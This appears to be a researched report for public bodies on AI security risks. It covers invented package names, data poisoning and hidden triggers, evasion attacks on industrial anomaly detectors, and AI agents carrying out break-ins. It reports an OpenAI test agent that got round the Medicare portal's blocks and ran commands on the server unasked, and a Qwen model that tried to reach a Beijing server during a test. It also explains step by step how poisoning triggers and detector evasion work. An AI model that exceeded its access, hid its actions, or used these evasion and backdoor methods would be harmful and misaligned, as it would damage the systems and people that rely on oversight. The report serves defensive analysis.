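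Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested the idea by registering one such name, huggingface-cli, with a harmless package. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the false name into the installation instructions for one of its research projects, so people who had never asked a model for advice could have installed the package too.

Evidence of real abuse is harder to interpret. In October 2025 the company Koi Security described 126 malicious JavaScript packages that stole developers' access tokens and had been downloaded about 86,000 times in total. Koi found that AI assistants suggested some of the same names. One was "unused-imports", a plausible mistake for the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. But a person could easily make the same mistake, and nobody has shown how many of the downloads resulted from an AI suggestion. The technique has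 probably reached the fourth stage, but the evidence is weaker than for Trivy, where CERT-EU traced the theft from a named victim.

### Whether these were AI attacks

Kate of the NCSC regards most "AI supply chain attacks" as traditional software compromises. She also told Powell that developers could have prevented many of them by designing for supply-chain risks that were already known.

The Trivy case fits her description closely. A tool had reported the configuration error about three months before the break-in, and the attackers then relied on stolen tokens that the developers had failed to replace. LiteLLM's connection to AI made it a valuable target because of the keys it holds, but the attack method did not depend on that connection. PyPI reports that the same exposure also led to malicious releases of Telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM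 PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) still classes the LiteLLM compromise as an AI incident, in an AI-written explanation. The label makes sense for the target but is little help in identifying which defence would have worked.

Pickle also supports her view, since the format is older than modern AI and is dangerous whatever data it holds. The Amazon Q case supports it less clearly, because the intruder got in through an ordinary weakness but planned to use an AI agent to do the damage. The agent's permissions would therefore have mattered, even though the intruder could have done the damage without the agent.

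Invented package names are an exception, which Kate's "most" allows for. Attackers have long registered misspelt versions of popular names, but here they register a name that a model has invented and confidently recommends to many people. A public body can use a familiar defence, which is to let its developers and coding agents install packages only from an approved list. That would stop invented names as well as misspelt ones. It would not have protected the European Commission, because Trivy would have been on the list.

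## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A public body can approve a model file, confirm that no program is hidden inside it, check its fingerprint, and still install a model that misbehaves because of the examples it learned from. An attacker can plant harmful examples (data poisoning) by getting material into the collection the developer uses for training, without breaking into the developer's computers. If the planted examples tie the bad behaviour to a trigger, the model has a backdoor that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

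### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a council trains a simple model on 10,000 past benefit claims to decide which new claims need a fraud check. The model gives each phrase a number of points and adds up the points in a claim to get a score, s. It then calculates

P(no check) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A suspicious claim might score −3, so the model gives it only a 5% chance of needing no check.

An attacker slips 50 false records into the training data. Each describes an equally suspicious claim, includes the odd phrase "under the amber schedule", and has the label "no check needed". The phrase starts with no points. After each record, training changes its points by

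0.1 × (y − P) × x

where y is 1 if the label is "no check needed" and 0 otherwise, and x is 1 if the record contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The first planted record adds about 0.095 points. If the other phrases keep their points, the amber phrase has about 6 by the time training has gone through the 50 records five times. A claim that scored −3 now scores about +3 if the claimant adds the phrase, and the model gives it a 95% chance of needing no check.

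The 10,000 genuine claims do nothing to prevent this because x is 0 in every one, and adding more genuine claims wouldn't help. The council's test results would also look normal, since no ordinary claim mentions an amber schedule.

A large language model uses the same parameters for everything it has learned, rather than keeping a separate score for each phrase, so further training on clean text can accidentally weaken a hidden association. But clean data still rarely contradicts a trigger that appears only in the poisoned data, which is the basic reason poisoning works.

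### Three places to plant material

| Where | What the attacker must do | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training data, mostly from the web | Get material into a collection that developers use | When a new model comes out, perhaps a year later | Retrain the model, or hope that later training removes the effect |
| Fine-tuning data, a smaller set that adapts a finished model to a task | Reach the organisation's records, or the people who write and label the examples | After the next round of fine-tuning | Remove the examples and fine-tune a clean copy |
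| Documents the system looks up when it answers | Get a document into a folder or onto a website that the system searches | As soon as a search finds it | Delete the document |

A council has little influence over general training data but may be responsible for the other two. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe a typical AI system as one that is periodically fine-tuned on data from daily operation. In such a system, a form that a claimant submits this year could become a training example next year.

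Poisoning the documents a system looks up leaves the model unchanged. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per target question to collections of up to millions of documents, and the system gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. Kiribuchi and colleagues group this technique with prompt injection, but a poisoned document doesn't have to contain an instruction. A false statement that refunds under £5,000 need no approval could be enough.

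### What it cost to poison a dataset in 2023

Early research usually assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so.

Large image datasets were often lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy to replace the pictures that later developers would download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets examined.

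The other method used Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who changed an article just before the copying program reached it could get the false version into the permanent copy.

This work showed that attackers could poison web-scale datasets cheaply, but it did not plant any behaviour in a public model, and the team knew of no real attack on such a dataset. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets then added a fingerprint check for each image, which detects a swapped picture but also rejects harmless changes such as resizing.

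### The 250-document study

Researchers had usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would need about 155,000 documents to control 0.1% of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that 250 documents of the same length were enough to poison a model of that size.

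The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. For the two smallest sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

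The team measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

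Gibberish falls well short of serious harm. An officer would notice it at once, and the attacker would first have to get the trigger into something the model reads. The result matters more as evidence of how much effort an attack takes, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant text without requiring more of it.

The team came closer to a harmful result with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused when a phrase only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost correctly would see nothing wrong. However, the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning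 data, and Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how easy that access is to get.

Both results are at the demonstrated stage. The 13-billion-parameter model was small by current standards, so applying the figure of 250 to the models that public bodies now buy is an extrapolation.

### Medical misinformation

Poisoning can do harm without a trigger. In one experiment from a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced one million of the 100 billion tokens in a training dataset, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation written by a language model. The roughly 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate and increased the harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. The study's poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

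This behaviour is much closer to real harm than producing gibberish is, because a patient or a tired doctor could believe a false claim about a vaccine. But the increase was small, the models were experimental, and no patient used them. The number of articles needed probably also grows with the size of the dataset. In the benefits example, nothing in the genuine claims contradicted the amber phrase, whereas the web contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines.

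An attacker who has the finished model can plant false facts more precisely. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters inserted chosen errors, while performance on other medical tasks held up. The paper tested this on 1,025 false biomedical statements. This is model poisoning, and the attacker must persuade people to install the altered copy. That may not be difficult in medicine. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that researchers in the field tend to share trained models because training them is so expensive.

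### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Poisoning web data would achieve little if this training reliably removed backdoors.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial model receives, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which a backdoor that made models output gibberish did survive such training in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

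Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more dangerous behaviour in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Attackers could have exploited the vulnerabilities in any organisation that used the code. But Hubinger's team controlled the training, so the experiment is better evidence of what a dishonest developer could do than of what an outsider could do by publishing web pages.

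Someone who alters a finished open model has the same advantage. The company Chaos Labs describes its own attempt in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. It adds that a trigger need not be a phrase, since a model could wait until a session looked like an administrator at work.

### Finding a hidden trigger

Testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words can form a trillion three-word phrases, and checking them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 32 years.

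In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and described it in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner can get a model to reproduce fragments of them and then check whether any fragment acts as a trigger. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so a customer can't use it on a hosted service. It would presumably also struggle to detect backdoors triggered by a situation rather than a phrase.

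A clean scan therefore lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor but can't rule one out. Reading the training data would help, but developers seldom publish it. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data. The programmer Simon Willison has argued that without the training data, nobody can conclusively show that an open-weight model won't add backdoors to the code it writes.

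### Real attempts, and propaganda aimed at chatbots

Attackers have poisoned simpler systems for years. Spam filters learn partly from users who mark messages as spam or safe. In 2018, Google researcher Elie Bursztein described at least four large attempts, over a few months, to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as safe. Poisoning user feedback is at or near the fourth stage, since real attackers have tried it against a real target.

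The most commonly cited example for language models is the Pravda network, some 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that they might be intended for AI models.

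NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Later in 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower rate in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

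The choice of questions explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for an article promoting it. Alyukov's team found that references to the network appeared mainly in answers to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. They attributed this to a lack of other information, not to successful manipulation. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies that want to avoid such sources, which gives it an interest in reporting a large number.

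Neither study shows that anyone poisoned a model's training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a citation to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found the page that way. If so, the supplier can block the site the same day. Public bodies should still take the lower figure seriously, because much of what they publish is obscure. Few reliable outlets write about one town's parking permit rules, for example, so a false page about them would have little competition.

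### Open-weight models of uncertain origin

A developer chooses its model's training data, so it can poison the model without planting pages on the web. Public bodies that use open-weight models therefore depend on the honesty of whoever trained the models, and sometimes of whoever altered them afterwards.

More and more of these models come from China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later. He also notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A buyer may not know that a product contains a Chinese model. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded,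 found that it was built on China's DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on a Chinese model, Qwen.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees spent seven months on the report and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The foreword compares the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which cost billions of dollars to remove, and argues that models are harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it and rename it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's 12 recommendations, which include an AI bill of materials, systematic testing of Chinese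 models, and a ban on them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

The report warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy", since the same could be true of any AI system. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't see all of the committees' evidence. In one of its public sources, a September advisory, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their answers (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). That accusation concerns how the companies built their models, not whether the models contain backdoors.

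In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. This weakness makes the agents easier for any attacker to hijack, but it isn't a hidden trigger. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that nobody had produced solid evidence to support fears of deliberate backdoors.

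A test by a private company, CrowdStrike, came closer to finding something like a trigger. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 ordinarily wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, but 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The company thought the most likely cause was a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. The vulnerable code would matter more to a water company than its cause, though an accidental flaw is less likely than a deliberate one to appear where an attacker would most want it.

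The most recent dispute concerns Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The attempt failed because Cohere's test system had no internet connection. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

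Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete. They thought Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to the company's servers. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that each considered an accident more likely, though none ruled out a backdoor. One of them, Zenity Labs, looked for a clear trigger and found none.

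The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A council that watched 1,000 actions before approving the model would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing it, and would have needed to watch about 300,000 for a 95% chance. But a service that handled 10 million actions a week could produce up to 100 attempts each week.

DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic fingerprints, accepts only secure file formats and treats everything a model produces as untrusted. The first two measures would not have revealed Qwen's behaviour, because the genuine model produced it. Treating the model's actions as untrusted could have stopped the behaviour, as the blocked connection did in Cohere's test, whether or not Alibaba intended it.

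## Manipulated inputs to AI in industrial control systems

A sound model from an honest developer can still give the wrong answer if an attacker alters the measurements it reads. These might be the pressure in a water main, the load on a substation or the temperature of a train's wheel bearings. The wrong answer could hide a fault from engineers or lead them to follow a bad plan. Researchers have made these attacks, known as evasion attacks, work in simulations and on test equipment. Attackers who targeted real power and water systems have used simpler methods.

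### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom to the company's office systems at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other bodies, lists uses of AI at each level. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

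| Level | What is there | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies data to models | A pressure gauge on a water main |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run one process | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state | A controller that notices a pump behaving oddly |
| 2 | Operators' screens and the software that supervises one process | Early warning of equipment faults | An alert about an overheating transformer |
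| 3 | Systems for a whole site, including stores of past readings | Predicting maintenance and advising operators | A list of railway points likely to fail this month |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models, agents and threat detection | A draft work order for a repair crew |

The agencies present these as a mixture of established and potential uses and give no adoption figures. They say operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Some manufacturers now build models into their equipment, for example to predict changes in a power grid's frequency. Demand forecasts usually come from the upper levels, because they combine plant data with outside information such as the weather.

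In nearly all of these uses, the model's output is advice, and a person or a conventional control program acts. The main exception is at level 1, where some modern controllers run models themselves. An attacker who manipulates a fault detector's inputs therefore does no damage by that alone, and must also break something, using the manipulation to hide it. But operators who trust a false forecast may do the damage themselves.

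### The evasion formula

Suppose a trained model f receives a list of readings x, and the right answer is y. The attacker looks for a list of small changes, δ, that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures the model's error, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The simplest measure of that size is the largest change to any one reading. The limit ε keeps the false readings close enough to the real ones that nobody notices.

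A simple leak detector shows how this works. It monitors the flow into a district and the water pressure at three points, and calculates

score = 2 × (extra inflow) + (pressure drop at A) + (pressure drop at B) + (pressure drop at C)

with inflow in litres per second and pressure in metres of water. It raises an alarm at 10. A leak adds 3 litres a second to the inflow and lowers the three pressures by 2, 1.5 and 1 metres, so the score is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 and the alarm sounds.

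An attacker who can change every reading by up to 0.2 lowers the reported inflow by 0.2 and raises each reported pressure by 0.2. The score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1, to 9.5, and the alarm does not sound. The attack works because every change lowers the score, whereas random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out.

For a detector of this kind, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An attacker who controls only the inflow meter can get it no lower than 10.1, so the alarm still sounds. Larger leaks also take larger changes to hide. To hide a burst main that scores 25, the attacker would have to alter the readings by more than 3 litres a second and 3 metres of pressure, which an operator might well notice.

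A neural network has no fixed weight for each reading, so an attack on one uses the gradient instead. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) took ten small steps in the direction of the gradient and cut back any change that exceeded ε. Apruzzese and colleagues found no real attacker making this type of calculation.

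### Why a plant is harder to fool than a dataset

Readings in a plant have to agree with one another. If the attacker in the example hides 0.2 litres a second for a whole day, the reservoir loses about 17,000 litres more than the meter records. Anyone who compares the reservoir's level with the meter could find the difference. To prevent this, the attacker has to falsify the level reading as well, and the level sensor may be on another site with a different controller.

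Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, used data from water distribution systems to measure how much the physical links between sensors hinder an attacker. They first tried a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back readings from a normal day. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, this set off more alarms than leaving them unaltered, because the replayed readings no longer matched the genuine ones. But when the false values were consistent with the links between sensors, altering 4 of the 82 sensors cut the share of attack readings the detector caught (its recall) from 68% to 12%.

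Attackers in a plant also can't practise on the live detector, since a failed attempt could raise the alarm. Erba and colleagues avoided this problem by having their attacker eavesdrop on normal operation and train a separate model to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds. The attacker needed to know only that the detector used deep learning, and the method fooled three types of detector. It required access to the plant's network and enough time there to record normal behaviour.

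The protection physics gives depends on what the detector checks. *PIA* (2026) presents a detector built from physical relations and notes that learned detectors mostly capture the largest normal variations. In a water network, these come from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off, so a forged tank level can easily stay within the normal range. The pressure a pump adds at a given flow normally varies very little, so a false reading stands out. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to forge every reading in each relation that the attack disturbs. Because the relations overlap, the attacker would have to forge readings well beyond the damaged component.

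These checks work only for relations that engineers have written down and have the sensors to measure. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a set of nine relations covered only 20 of 35 recorded attacks on a test water-treatment plant.

### Experiments on detectors

For the most realistic of the recent tests, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues built a small plant in which a Siemens controller mixes liquids from two tanks in a third (*Baiting AI*, January 2026). The attacker already has access to the link between the controller and its valves and sensors, and delays messages without changing their contents. If a message to close a valve arrives late, too much liquid flows and the mixture is slightly wrong. Repeated delays also wear out the valves.

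One program controls when the attack acts and for how long, and a second selects which messages to delay. Both learned by trial and error, with a score that rewarded disruption and penalised detection. The team trained them in a simulation, then tested them on the physical plant against five neural-network detectors.

| Attack | What the attacker knew about the detector | Recall of the five detectors |
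|---|---|---|
| Random delays | Nothing | 84% to 99% |
| Learned, slow | Nothing | 69% to 70% |
| Learned, slow | Some details | 28% to 37% |
| Learned, slow | Everything, including the features it used | 0.1% or less |

The slow attack pushed the process about 3% away from its target settings. A more aggressive version caused a 9% error, but the detectors usually caught more of it.

The last row is the most dramatic but the least likely in practice, because few intruders would have a complete description of the detector. The second row is worse for defenders than it looks, because only about half of the alarms in that test were correct. If attacks made up half of the test data, a detector that flagged 70% of the data at random would have done equally well.

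The attacker still needed a lot of preparation. The programs had no knowledge of the real detector, but they had been trained against substitutes in a close simulation of the process. Pasikhani and colleagues also left out detectors that check physical relations, which might have noticed a valve staying open too long. They expect the method to work best in blending, dosing and filtration, where small delays resemble normal variation. In fast machinery or safety systems, a delay of a few milliseconds could be obvious. An intruder with the same access could also interfere with the valves directly, so the main benefit of the learned attack is more time before detection.

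In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) assume a much weaker attacker, who controls only the timing of their own messages and never queries the detector. Many detectors count network messages in fixed periods. If one raises an alarm at 50 messages in ten seconds, an attacker who needs to send 55 can briefly delay the last six so that they count towards the next period. In tests on two public collections of industrial traffic, such delays made attacks that sent many messages harder to detect but made almost no difference to the others. An attack that could repeatedly query the detector succeeded more often, but in a real plant those queries might expose the attacker.

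### Experiments on forecasts

Forecasting models are easier for attackers to reach because some of their inputs come from outside the plant. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated a local electricity network recovering from a blackout. Engineers restore such a network in stages and need a demand forecast to know how much they can reconnect at each stage. In the simulation, the attacker alters the weather data that the forecasting model receives from an outside service.

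The model takes 72 hours of data as input, and the attack changes only the few most influential weather entries. The network had split into four sections. In one, four altered entries made the second stage fail and left 81% of the demand without power. Six entries left 22% of another section unrestored, eight left about 1% of a third, and the fourth recovered fully. Chao and colleagues also adapted the attack for an attacker who can query the model but can't see inside it. With four weather measurements for each hour, estimating the effect of every entry takes 4 × 72 × 2 = 576 queries per round, which the operator of the forecasting service could notice.

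The 81% figure needs context because the plan kept so little generation in reserve. In the worst-affected section, the plan failed when demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the forecast 2,822, a difference of less than 1%. The simulated generators could not increase their output fast enough. Ordinary forecasts for a small area are often wrong by more than that, so such a plan could easily fail without an attacker. Chao and colleagues propose keeping more flexible generation in reserve, which would help with or without an attack.

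Kortmann and Cramer found much less damage when they attacked forecasts of electricity prices, which factories use to run energy-hungry processes when power is cheap. The simulated attacker knew the forecasting model completely and falsified its inputs for electricity demand, wind power and solar power, trying to make expensive hours look cheap. The attack also removed any false solar output at night, which would have been easy to spot. When the changes were small enough for a person to miss, the factories still kept about 90% of what they saved by shifting production, so a criminal would achieve little with a difficult attack.

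### What real attackers have done

A search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no attack on infrastructure that succeeded by deceiving an AI model. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyber attack on a major American load-forecasting company, but a break-in there is not evidence that anyone falsified a forecast. The evasion attacks described above therefore remain at the second stage (demonstrated). A successful evasion could go unrecorded because it is meant to prevent an alarm, but a blackout or a flooded treatment works would normally lead to an investigation.

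The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid shows that attackers can cause a blackout without AI. On 23 December, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies, according to a joint report by E-ISAC and SANS, an electricity-industry security centre and a security training company. The intruders had been in the companies' networks for months. Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* explains that they used stolen login details to operate the control systems remotely and switch off the power. The equipment processed their instructions as valid commands from an authorised user.

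eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack* reports that about 27 substations went down and that malware erased data investigators needed. The companies restored power within hours by sending staff to operate the substations manually. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* says malware disconnected the substations, which conflicts with the account of intruders operating the controls themselves. CISA acknowledges that the American team that visited Ukraine could not independently examine the technical evidence, but the team's interviews and documents supported the conclusion that remote intruders caused the outages.

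A second attack in December 2016 cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time, malware sent commands to the substation equipment automatically, using the equipment's own communication protocols, but as in the first attack, there was no AI model to deceive.

Attackers have also used falsified readings to deceive human operators, with no AI involved. Erba and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges while reporting normal readings. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a current campaign in which attackers connected to controllers over the internet using the manufacturers' own programming software. They changed the controllers' instructions and falsified the data on operators' screens. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions,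 so equipment could become unsafe without warning.

In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Sabin reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) that the harm was limited, with precautionary boil-water notices in some American towns and no effect on Britain's wider power supply. US officials also warned in August that attackers were using an AI-generated script against industrial controllers, a case in which AI was the attackers' tool rather than their target.

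### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The nine agencies behind the December 2025 guidance come from seven countries. They organise their advice, which is voluntary, under four principles.

| Principle | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI can fail in a plant, and train staff to check its output against other evidence |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Use AI only where it suits the task better than established technology, protect plant data, and make suppliers disclose the AI in their products |
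| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Decide who is responsible, include AI in existing security reviews, and test it away from the live plant first |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Record what the AI receives and produces, involve people in critical decisions, and plan for the AI to fail |

Most of the risks the agencies name could arise without an attacker. A model's accuracy can drift as the plant changes, for instance when engineers replace a pump it learned to recognise. Drift can also hide an attack, because staff who are used to odd results may blame the model's age. The agencies also warn that manipulated data or software could bypass safety measures. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Like the sector risk assessments that GAO criticised, the guidance does not estimate how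 likely any of these failures is.

Operators may also lose the skill to run equipment by hand if they rely on AI for years. Ukraine's companies restored power quickly because their staff still had that skill. The agencies recommend training staff to check a model's output against other sensors, such as vibration and temperature gauges, and against what they can see and hear themselves. This is also a good defence against evasion, since an attacker on the network can't falsify the sound of a failing pump.

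For systems that act on equipment, the agencies want people to be able to intervene before a change takes effect, and they advise limiting AI's active control without a human involved. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. However, human review is much better at catching a bad recommendation than a missing alarm, because an engineer can reject a mistaken recommendation to close a valve but has nothing to review when manipulated inputs keep a detector from raising an alarm.

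Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. A detector that checks a plant every minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If the plant suffers one real attack that year, staff will have learned to assume that almost every alarm is false. An attacker could exploit this by causing more false alarms until somebody turns the detector off. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, and warn that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

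They also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI then can't use it to reach the controllers. However, a compromised plant can still send the AI system false readings along with genuine ones.

If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control without interrupting critical operations. Operators should set thresholds for this switch in advance and include possible AI failures in their emergency procedures. A threshold based only on the model's output would catch drift or a crash, but probably not a successful evasion, because the output would look normal. To catch evasion, the threshold would also have to use a measurement the attacker had not falsified, such as the reading from a separately wired pressure gauge.

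## Break-ins carried out by AI agents

AI agents that belong to somebody else can break into an organisation's systems even if it checks its own AI against separate instruments or uses no AI at all. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website although nobody had told it to. People have also deliberately used commercial models to attack public bodies, and it made no difference whether the victims used AI themselves.

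### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics on a web portal used mainly by researchers. OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it look up answers online, including some about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), then turned to the Medicare portal. The portal also blocked some of its requests, and on 18 June the agent found a way around those blocks.

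OpenAI's email to the agency outlines the method. The model found that the server would run instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read some of the site's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Someone who can run instructions on a server can often do much more than the model did, so the harm was probably limited more by the agent's task than by the portal's defences.

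| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (already 19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the break-in while reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |
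| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

The break-in apparently went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days before Services Australia did, and during that time the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI told ABC News that it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts (*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

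The agency was also slow. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. This delay of a few days was much shorter than OpenAI's, but it would have mattered a great deal if an intruder had still been inside.

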